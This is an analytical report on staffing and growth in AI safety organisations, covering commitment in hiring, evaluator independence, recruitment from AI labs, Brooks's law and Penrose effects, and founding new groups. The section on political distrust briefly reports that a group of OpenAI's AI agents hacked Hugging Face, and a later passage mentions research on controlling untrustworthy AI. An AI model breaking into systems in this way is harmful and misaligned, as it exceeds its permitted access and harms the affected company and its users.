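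| Evidence | Committed applicants who have it | Uncommitted applicants who have it | Share of those with it who are committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished a 30-hour course | 27 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 49% |
| Spent six months on unpaid AI safety work | 9 of 30 | 1 of 70 | 90% |

The unpaid work is far better evidence, but an employer that requires it loses 21 of the 30 committed applicants. Many of those 21 will have children or demanding jobs, and they are also likely to have the most experience.

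Fellowships offer another way to prove commitment, but Zurek points out that they mainly select for research skills. A generalist's best chance of getting a job is therefore often a personal connection who can vouch for their commitment. This puts people outside the network at a disadvantage.

Employers could get better evidence by asking candidates which part of the organisation's work they think is mistaken. A candidate who has only learned the right phrases will find this harder than explaining why AI is dangerous. Employers could also ask a former manager how the candidate behaved when nobody was checking, since that is what they hope to predict from commitment.

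Training programmes have less reason than employers to insist on commitment. Zurek expects fellows who start out less committed to be more likely to leave the field afterwards, but notes that a programme can make more difference to those who stay.

### Does commitment improve work elsewhere?

Economists have tested some of these ideas in other mission-driven work. In *Motivating Agents* (2016), Carpenter and Gong asked students which side they preferred in the US presidential race, then weeks later randomly assigned them to prepare letters for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Students produced much more for a candidate they supported. Paying by results raised output mainly among those assigned to the campaign they didn't favour, so money can replace some of the missing commitment where an employer can count the output.

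Commitment can also lower the pay people ask for. Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) describes experiments in two online job markets, in which workers asked for less if they first learned about the employer's charitable activities. The jobs were short, however, and it is easier to accept slightly lower pay for a day than for a career.

For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues ran an experiment with Zambia's government as it hired about 300 community health workers across 48 districts. Recruitment posters for the same job emphasised helping the community in some districts and career prospects in others. The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired through them were more able and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of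 underweight children in their areas fell by about a quarter compared with the other districts.

Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) studied the recruitment of health promoters in Ugandan villages. When the advertisement suggested higher earnings, more people applied, but fewer of the most socially motivated did. The socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

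Both studies suggest that an employer should want committed staff. Their results differ on whether offering more drives such people away, perhaps because the Zambian government could choose the best from a large pool while the Ugandan recruiters often had few applicants. AI safety employers with hundreds of applicants are closer to the Zambian case, so advertising good pay and careers would probably do them little harm. But the health workers only had to care about their neighbours, and neither experiment tested whether staff work better when they share their employer's view of a disputed risk. Health workers' visits are also much easier to count than good research.

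### Political distrust

An employer that hires mainly people who share its views can also lose the trust of people who don't. Model evaluators faced this problem in September 2026, when AI companies and officials were discussing who should test advanced systems. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluator METR had investigated. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism.

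One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Company and safety officials said the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to testing their models.

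METR's reply covers payments and the timing of one appointment, but leaves the broader complaint about friendships and shared beliefs largely unanswered. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain. Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict for themselves, but it can't make an evaluator consider an explanation that nobody on the team finds plausible.

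In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that had called for companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring on the members' websites. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, is its former chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, but says that many members grew with money from effective altruism.

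These careers don't show that anyone slanted a result. Having worked at OpenAI may help Hedley spot misleading claims from the company. But if a dozen organisations share donors, former employers and a view of AI risk, their reaching similar conclusions is weaker evidence than if they had nothing in common.

The Trump administration's criticism was much broader. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described the movement's organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group, attacked METR in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), partly because METR's chief executive had supported open borders. A person's views on immigration have no bearing on whether their test of an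 AI model is sound, and an administration that wants to avoid regulation would probably have objected to worrying results from anyone.

Still, the movement's membership makes the attacks easier. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were men and the average age was 32. The survey covered the whole movement, so AI safety staff may differ, but an employer that recruits mostly through the movement will struggle to find conservatives or people in their fifties.

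The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public, since Nolan and Forlini also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But an evaluator depends less on public opinion than on the companies and officials who decide which evaluators to let in. Some of them may prefer a contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such a firm has no link to effective altruism, though it does have a commercial reason to keep its clients happy.

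An evaluator could put at least one qualified sceptic on each major investigation and promise to publish the sceptic's disagreements. This would test its conclusions better than another statement about funding. The evaluator would also have to hire somebody who fails its usual test of mission alignment.

### Competing with AI companies

Evaluators have a practical reason to recruit from the companies they assess. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that companies increasingly rely on details of how they trained their models to argue that the models are safe. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who follow the latest safety research. Many of them could otherwise work at the companies, so METR has to compete directly with those employers for staff.

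Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. Benton blamed competition between AI companies rather than Anthropic in particular, and doubted that politicians would act until the public could see how quickly the companies' systems were improving. At METR, Benton planned to work on making that progress visible and to show that independent checks were possible.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time. He had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on his post. His work at METR would include studying why models become misaligned and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai, another DeepMind researcher, resigned with a similar warning.

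These moves suggest that a shared mission can help a nonprofit recruit people it couldn't attract with money alone. But commitment doesn't always lead people away from the companies. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place to work, but thought it plausible enough to try. Benton described former colleagues who were frightened by the systems they were building but feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

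For researchers in general, moves between companies seem far more common than moves to nonprofits. Zeki, which tracks where researchers work, found that of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60% (Fortune, 2026). Safety researchers are a small part of this group and may choose differently.

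Governments compete for the same people. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former DeepMind researcher describes joining the UK's AI Security Institute believing this meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. The institute went on to study methods for controlling untrustworthy AI before any developer had put them in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring for this purpose.

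### Does METR take people from other safety work?

Barnes has said she tries not to draw people away from other good work. In an online discussion, she estimated that only two or three of METR's staff had been in full-time technical AI safety jobs immediately before they joined. A critic who read the staff list recognised about half the names and listed 14 people, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years. The critic thought most of them would otherwise have worked on a related project.

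Barnes and the critic were partly counting different people. Barnes had left out those who came from grantmaking, policy, part-time projects or university, and she added that some had personal reasons that would have made other jobs difficult. She accepted that her first statement had been too strong. The critic accepted that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but thought that founders, communicators and other generalists were more valuable than technical researchers, and that leaving them out therefore hid much of the loss.

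Barnes also named about 30 people who had joined Anthropic after working on AI safety elsewhere. By her account, 21 had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked on safety full-time at universities or nonprofits. She wrote the list from memory and expected a couple of mistakes. Even so, nine people is a large loss for a field in which many groups have fewer than 20 staff. The list also suggests that Anthropic has drawn far more experienced researchers from other safety work than METR has.

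Whether such a move helps depends on who fills the old job. Suppose METR hires a researcher from Anthropic, Anthropic replaces them with someone from Redwood Research, and Redwood hires a new graduate. METR gains an experienced researcher and the field gains a junior one, but Redwood has to train the graduate with one fewer person available to do it. If Anthropic instead hires a physicist who has never worked on safety, Redwood loses nobody. Barnes can track where her recruits come from, but to learn how METR's hiring affects the field, someone would also have to track who fills the jobs they left.

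## How fast can an organisation grow before its work suffers?

METR has about 35 staff, and its founder would like it to be many times larger. If another 35 suitable people joined next month, the current staff would have to explain the work to them, answer their questions and check their first results. For a while, METR might finish fewer studies. Economists have studied this problem in growing firms, and software engineers have studied it in late projects.

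### Managers' time

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that the time of a firm's existing managers limits how fast it can grow, even if it has money and customers. A firm can hire a capable manager from elsewhere, but the newcomer doesn't know the staff, the methods or what has already failed. Managers become effective partly by working together, and a firm can't get that experience by hiring. The existing managers therefore have to train the new ones while planning the expansion and running the business. If they take on too many newcomers at once, the current work suffers.

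Later economists named this the Penrose effect. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a firm can't stay efficient if it grows fast for several periods in a row, so firms that expect this slow down after a period of fast growth.

This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. Once the new managers know the work, they and the people who trained them have time for the firm's next expansion. By this reasoning, a group that grows from 10 people to 15, waits a year and then grows to 22 should have less trouble than one that grows from 10 to 22 at once.

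*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. It separated growth from ordinary hiring from growth from buying other firms. If a firm's growth from ordinary hiring was 10 percentage points higher in one year, its growth the next year was roughly 4.4 points lower. The drop was about 5 points in firms with fewer than 11 employees, which is about the size of many AI safety groups, and about 3 points in larger firms. Lockett and colleagues had found the same pattern in 11,525 Swedish firms in the 1980s and 1990s.

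These results fit Penrose's theory, but they support it less strongly than readers might expect from the number of firms. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues compared each firm with its own average over about four years. If a firm hires unusually many people in one year, its other years will tend to fall below that average, even if its managers were never short of time. A firm may also stop hiring because it has filled its vacancies. The study measured headcount, so it can't show whether fast growth made anyone's work worse.

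### Late software projects

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described a related problem in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He argued that managers can exchange people for months only when workers can divide a task and do their parts without talking to each other, as cotton pickers can. Programmers can't. New programmers need training, which costs more the more of them there are, and everyone then has to coordinate. If each person's part depends on everyone else's, the number of pairs who must coordinate is

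n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs, and 35 people form 595. The larger group has 3.5 times as many people but 13 times as many pairs.

An organisation can avoid most of this by dividing into teams. Five teams of seven contain 105 pairs of colleagues, and if only the team leaders deal with other teams, there are just 10 more pairs. But the organisation then needs five people who can lead a team, and senior staff are the hardest people to hire in this field.

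Brooks's main example is a job that a manager expects to take three people four months. They need two months to finish the first quarter. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two make progress. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month to go. Redividing the work among five people also wastes some of what was already done and makes testing take longer. Brooks concluded that the job would finish as late as if the manager had added nobody. His general rule, now called Brooks's Law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

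Training alone doesn't produce that result in this example. Five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the job would finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed five. The new staff would make no difference if dividing the work again and testing it took another three person-months. Brooks didn't estimate how much time this would take.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, thought even Brooks's estimate of training time was far too high. He doubted that three people could do enough in two months for newcomers to need a month to learn it. He also pointed out that managers of late projects usually believe they are nearly finished when they have many months to go, so new staff have plenty of time to become useful. He accepted that adding people eventually does harm, but thought this happened later than Brooks claimed, especially in projects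 with good documentation and clearly divided tasks. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* cites a 1999 study by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, which found that adding people always makes a late project more expensive but doesn't always delay it further.

Young AI safety groups often lack good documentation, as Open Philanthropy did during its 2018 hiring trials. Research groups that are still deciding what to study also find it hard to divide their work. Brooks's pessimism about adding staff probably fits such groups better than it fits an established software company.

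### Do people in larger teams produce less?

Researchers can study this question using open-source software projects, because records of who made each change are public. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, sampled 201 projects whose teams ranged from a few people to more than 800. They found that output per person fell as teams grew, which they attributed to changes in how people worked together. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analyses with four data-collection tools and found the same relationship each time.

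Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the output of open-source teams can grow faster than their headcount. Gote and colleagues think that such results can come from how researchers choose projects and measure output. Most projects on GitHub, which hosts open-source software, are personal, inactive or tiny, so a random sample contains few large teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), which reviews the dispute, describes one analysis in which the advantage of size began to shrink once a team had more than ten members. An organisation of 35 therefore can't rely on that advantage.

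Open-source projects are only loosely comparable to AI safety groups. Many open-source contributors are volunteers, and a popular project attracts people who fix one small thing and leave. They lower average output per person without slowing anyone else down. Total output can also rise while output per person falls. If a team grows from 10 people to 20 and average output per person falls by 20%, the team still produces 60% more.

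In the book's *Notes and References*, Brooks cites V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who thought a large project could sustain staff growth of 30% a year. Vyssotsky expected faster growth to strain the informal relationships through which people communicate. This is one engineer's estimate from half a century ago, but it is a rough standard for comparison. 80,000 Hours grew its staff by 53% from 2022 to 2024, or about 24% a year, and called this moderate.

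### What newcomers cost at first

A simple formula shows how hiring can reduce a group's output in the short run:

output = E − cN + qN

E is the number of experienced staff and N the number of newcomers. Each newcomer takes up a share c of an experienced person's time and produces a share q of what an experienced person would. Suppose a group of ten hires another ten, each of whom takes up 40% of an experienced person's time and produces 20% as much:

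10 − (0.4 × 10) + (0.2 × 10) = 8

The group has doubled its staff and produces a fifth less. If it had hired only two people, its output would have fallen to 9.6.

Output rises if q is larger than c and falls if q is smaller. If the ten newcomers already know the field, each might take up 20% of a colleague's time and produce 60% as much as a colleague does. Output would then rise to 14 immediately. This helps explain why employers with many junior applicants still wait for experienced ones.

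The most important assumption is how long the newcomers take to learn. If they eventually need only 10% of a colleague's time and produce 80% as much, the group's output rises to 17. Hiring them is then a good investment if they learn in six months, but a much riskier one if they take two years.

A group can also choose who trains the newcomers. In the first example, training takes up the equivalent of four experienced people's time. If four people do all of it, the other six can keep working on whatever is most urgent. If all ten share it, each loses two days a week.

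### How fast supervisors can multiply

In the long run, a group can grow only as fast as it gains people who can supervise others. If it trains them all itself, their number grows each year at a rate of

mp/T − a

Here m is the number of trainees per supervisor, p the share of trainees who become supervisors, T the length of the training in years, and a the share of supervisors who leave each year. Suppose each supervisor has three trainees, 30% of whom become supervisors after two years, and 15% of supervisors leave each year:

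(3 × 0.3)/2 − 0.15 = 0.30

At 30% a year, the number of supervisors doubles in about 2.3 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 20% of supervisors leave each year | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Each supervisor has two trainees | 15% | 4.6 years |
| Training takes three years | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 15% of trainees become supervisors | 7.5% | 9.2 years |
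| 10% of trainees become supervisors | 0% | Never |

Losing 20% of staff a year is realistic. Brooks's notes cite F. J. Corbató of MIT, who thought any long project should expect to replace that share of its people every year.

The most important assumption is the share of trainees who become supervisors. Halving the number of trainees would slow growth just as much as halving this share, but a group can choose how many trainees it takes. It learns how many will make good supervisors only after years of training them. The share is also likely to fall if the group hurries. Suppose each supervisor takes six trainees instead of three, and because each trainee gets half the attention, only 15% become supervisors. The group then pays twice as many trainees, but its number of supervisors grows no faster than before.

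The formula also slightly overestimates growth, because it assumes that trainees are spread evenly over the two years. In a growing group, more of them are near the beginning. With this correction, the doubling time in the original example is about 3.3 years.

### Organisations that grew quickly

Several organisations in the field have grown much faster than 30% a year.

| Organisation | Before | After | Period |
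|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy (grantmakers) | 4 | 10 | One year |
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety team) | Not stated | Three times as many | One year |
| Rethink Priorities (all staff) | 2 | More than 60 | Several years from 2018 |
| Redwood Research (researchers) | 15 at its peak | 10 | By 2023 |

The first two cases come from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In it, Zurek suggests that growing any faster might have harmed the two funders' work, but she stresses that this is a guess and that neither funder has said so. Both teams were also small.

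Longview's four grantmakers took on six colleagues. By the first formula, the team's output would at first have fallen from 4 to 2.8 if the newcomers were inexperienced, but risen to 6.4 if they were experienced. A team growing this fast could therefore struggle or do very well, depending on whom it hired.

Rethink Priorities, which researches several causes including animal welfare and AI policy, grew from its two founders in 2018 to more than 60 staff. Much of this growth came late. In a review of its first five years, it estimated that its staff had done 95 to 100 years of full-time work, an average of about 20 people. Covering several causes may have made growth easier, because someone studying insects rarely has to coordinate with someone studying AI policy.

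By 2026, money seems to have been the limit on Rethink Priorities' growth. It planned a core budget of $7.5 million, with no growth, and said it could make good use of at least $9.3 million. It had a reason to say this because it was asking for donations, but a 24% increase is modest for an organisation that had grown so much.

Redwood Research started in 2021, had ten staff that October, and planned to become a laboratory that did a lot of alignment work. Its research team grew to 15 people, or 20 with interns, and it brought in another 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary interpretability programme. But its first big project, an attempt to train an AI model never to describe injuries, fell well short of its goal, and Redwood changed direction more than once. About ten people left, some of them in several rounds of layoffs, and by 2023 it had ten researchers.

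Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said its most important error so far had been trying to grow too quickly. He believed this had strained inexperienced managers, led to other mistakes and given some staff an unexpectedly bad experience. Redwood had expanded before it knew clearly what kind of research it wanted to produce or had shown that it could produce it reliably. Karnofsky, who sat on its board, and Ajeya Cotra had both warned him about this several times. Thomas had worried that waiting for clarity in such a confusing field would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he later decided he had been wrong.

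His account is credible because it doesn't flatter him. But outside critics thought the problem was that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers. They thought senior researchers would have known the first project was likely to fail, since hundreds of researchers had already tried similar things. Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it began. The two explanations could both be true, because a group with few experienced people can absorb fewer new staff.

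After shrinking, Redwood developed its work on AI control, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended another large grant to it. A group can evidently recover from growing too fast, though the people it laid off may view the episode less favourably.

### The costs of speed

When an organisation grows fast, hiring further down its list of applicants may do less harm than rushing the selection. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the second 30 people on the employer's list were only slightly worse on average than the first 30. The employer loses more if it drops the work test or the trial to save time, because it then knows less about everyone it hires.

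Standards can also slip because newcomers learn them from other newcomers. If a group of ten doubles every year and loses 15% of its original members each year, it has 40 people after two years, about seven of whom were there at the start. A new evaluator who wants to know how thorough a test should be will probably ask whoever sits nearby, and that person may have arrived six months earlier. A group can reduce this problem by writing down its standards and keeping examples of good work, but its most experienced people have to find time for this.

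Fast growth often makes an organisation dependent on one donor, since few donors can pay for it. Redwood's critics counted just over $21 million in funding, about a third of which was for running the Constellation office. About $20 million of that $21 million came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board. This may have made it easier for the funder to spot trouble early, as Karnofsky did, but Redwood could have closed if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it. FTX's foundation had promised Redwood another $6.6 million, which never arrived.

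If an organisation grows but its reserve doesn't, it has less time to react when funding stops. Suppose a group spends $3 million a year and has $3 million in reserve, enough for a year. It doubles its staff with a two-year grant of $3 million a year. If the donor doesn't renew the grant, the reserve will cover only six months of spending, and the group will probably have to lay off half its staff well before then. Some of those laid off will leave the field, taking their training with them. Those on work visas may have to leave the country.

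A group can reduce this risk by growing only to a size it could afford for, say, 18 months after losing its largest donor. But most of that donor's money then sits in the bank, which is what donors who expect powerful AI soon most want to avoid.

### If powerful AI is near

Some people in the field think there isn't time to grow carefully. Zurek writes that AI safety might have to grow very fast to solve alignment in time, and that the field should probably put a lot of effort into growth. If companies build AGI by 2030, a group that doubles its staff every five years won't double once before then, and it may do too little even if it has excellent standards and a healthy culture.

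We can use the first formula to examine this argument. Suppose the group of ten hires its ten inexperienced newcomers at once. Its output is 8 until they have learned the job and 17 afterwards, compared with 10 if it hires nobody. The table shows the total work it gains or loses by the time powerful AI arrives.

| Powerful AI arrives after | Newcomers learn in six months | Newcomers learn in two years |
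|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +2.5 person-years | −2 person-years |
| 2 years | +9.5 person-years | −4 person-years |
| 4 years | +23.5 person-years | +10 person-years |

With four years left until AGI, hiring ten people at once is worthwhile even if they learn slowly. Spreading those hires evenly over the four years would gain less than two person-years if each person took two years to learn, because the later recruits would barely finish their training. People who expect AGI around 2030 therefore have a strong argument for hiring quickly.

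The case for hiring people who need training is much weaker for those who expect AGI within a year or two. They should hire only people who can contribute almost immediately, and otherwise avoid taking up their experienced staff's time. Most people are unsure whether AGI will arrive that soon. If it were either one or four years away, and newcomers took two years to learn the job, hiring them would increase the expected amount of work done as long as the chance of four years was above 17%.

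These figures exclude salaries and are based on the assumption that the tenth newcomer learns as fast as the first. Penrose would have objected to that assumption, because trainers with too many newcomers give each one less help. If none of the ten ever learned the job, the group would lose two person-years of work every year.

The figures also don't account for differences in the quality of work. If a rushed evaluator wrongly reports that a dangerous model is safe, that mistake may do more harm than several correct reports do good, and the harm would be greatest when models are most powerful. Short timelines are therefore a better reason for fast growth in work that colleagues can check, such as building software for tests, than in work where one unnoticed mistake could be disastrous.

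Thomas acted on a similar argument for speed at Redwood and came to regret it. But Redwood had time to shrink and try something else. A group that grows too fast a year before AGI arrives won't have time to correct its mistake, and neither will a group that waits to grow until it feels ready.

### Alternatives to a larger team

A group that wants to grow could first hire a head of operations. In many small groups, a researcher runs recruitment, arranges visas and sets up payroll. Suppose a good head of operations halves the time colleagues spend on each newcomer, from 40% to 20%. The ten newcomers would then leave output at 10 instead of reducing it to 8. That saving is probably too optimistic for a research group, where newcomers mostly need help with research. A research manager would take more of that work off experienced staff. Both are hard to find, but finding one is still easier than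 finding ten researchers who need no help.

Contractors let a group do more without promising anyone a permanent job, and if the money stops, the group can let their contracts end. Outside collaborators did another 55 to 60 years of work for Rethink Priorities in its first five years, more than a third of the total. Contractors suit tasks that a manager can describe in advance and check afterwards, such as building a website or reviewing the literature on a narrow question. But they need instructions too, and they take what they learned with them when they leave. In the second formula they count as trainees who never become supervisors, so a group that relies on them for ten years could end up with no more senior staff than it had at the start.

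An organisation can also grow by merging with another. Penrose recognised that a firm which buys another gets managers who already know how to work together. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that buying another firm slightly reduced a Dutch company's other growth at first but increased it two to four years later, presumably once the company had combined the two staffs. The benefit was greatest when the two businesses were related but not too similar. An evaluator might therefore gain more from merging with a small security group than with another evaluator. However, nonprofits differ a great deal from Dutch companies, and the benefit might arrive too late for anyone with short AI timelines.

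### Starting new organisations

The remaining option is to have more organisations instead of larger ones. Two groups of ten have 90 pairs of colleagues in total, while one group of 20 has 190. A new group can also try an idea that an established one would reject. But each new organisation needs its own leader, accounts, board and fundraising, and gives busy grantmakers one more organisation to assess.

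New projects can hand some of this work to a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles their payroll, accounts and legal duties. Rethink Priorities did this for nine projects, according to its five-year review.

GovAI gives its entrepreneurs-in-residence more support, including a salary for 12 months and about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. It introduces them to donors and possible co-founders, gives them feedback, and can arrange a fiscal sponsor for those starting a nonprofit. It takes no share in what they create. They can leave early if their organisation is ready, and GovAI encourages them to change or drop an idea that isn't working.

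Salaries in Washington are typically $80,000 to $180,000, so each attempt costs about $230,000 to $330,000, not counting GovAI's staff time. If one resident in three started something useful, each useful organisation would cost roughly $700,000 to $1 million. That seems cheap, though it pays only for the beginning. $150,000 would employ one researcher for about six months at the bottom of METR's salary range, so a founder who wants to build an evaluator has to raise more money almost immediately.

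GovAI would like someone to start an organisation that tests models slightly less advanced than the best ones. GovAI says many evaluators turn down requests to test such models before release. A new organisation could take on this work without distracting the staff who test the most powerful models. GovAI's other suggestions include a group that quickly drafts standards for AI companies and one that places security engineers in hospitals and water systems.

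In late 2025 Coefficient Giving, which was short of staff, advertised for recruiters to help its grantmakers find people to start particular projects, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. It said that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Its examples included advising governments in neglected countries, detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the real world, and verifying international treaties on AI. Any founders the recruiters found would also have to hire staff. Coefficient Giving hoped to hire several recruiters but expected too few qualified people to apply.

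A lack of applications doesn't show that founders are scarce. People who could start a treaty-verification project may not know that anyone would pay for it, or may doubt that the money would last. Some may already run something else. If Coefficient Giving persuades the head of a good organisation to start another one, the field gains a project but may lose most of the value of the existing one.

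Several incubators also help founders, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and Constellation's incubator. Zurek, who found little evidence of a shortage of founders, thinks the way these programmes select people could be part of the problem. Founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or raise money, and in AI safety people mostly earn it through research. This could exclude someone who has built a successful charity or company but never published on AI, and it could encourage good researchers to become mediocre directors.

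Zurek guesses that the field could use more founders, but she also thinks it may already have enough of them and too little support. Funders should pay for recruiters and approach people outside the field if founders are scarce, or pay for more residencies, seed grants and fiscal sponsors if support is. Incubators could help funders decide by publishing how many applicants met their standard and how many of those they had to turn away.
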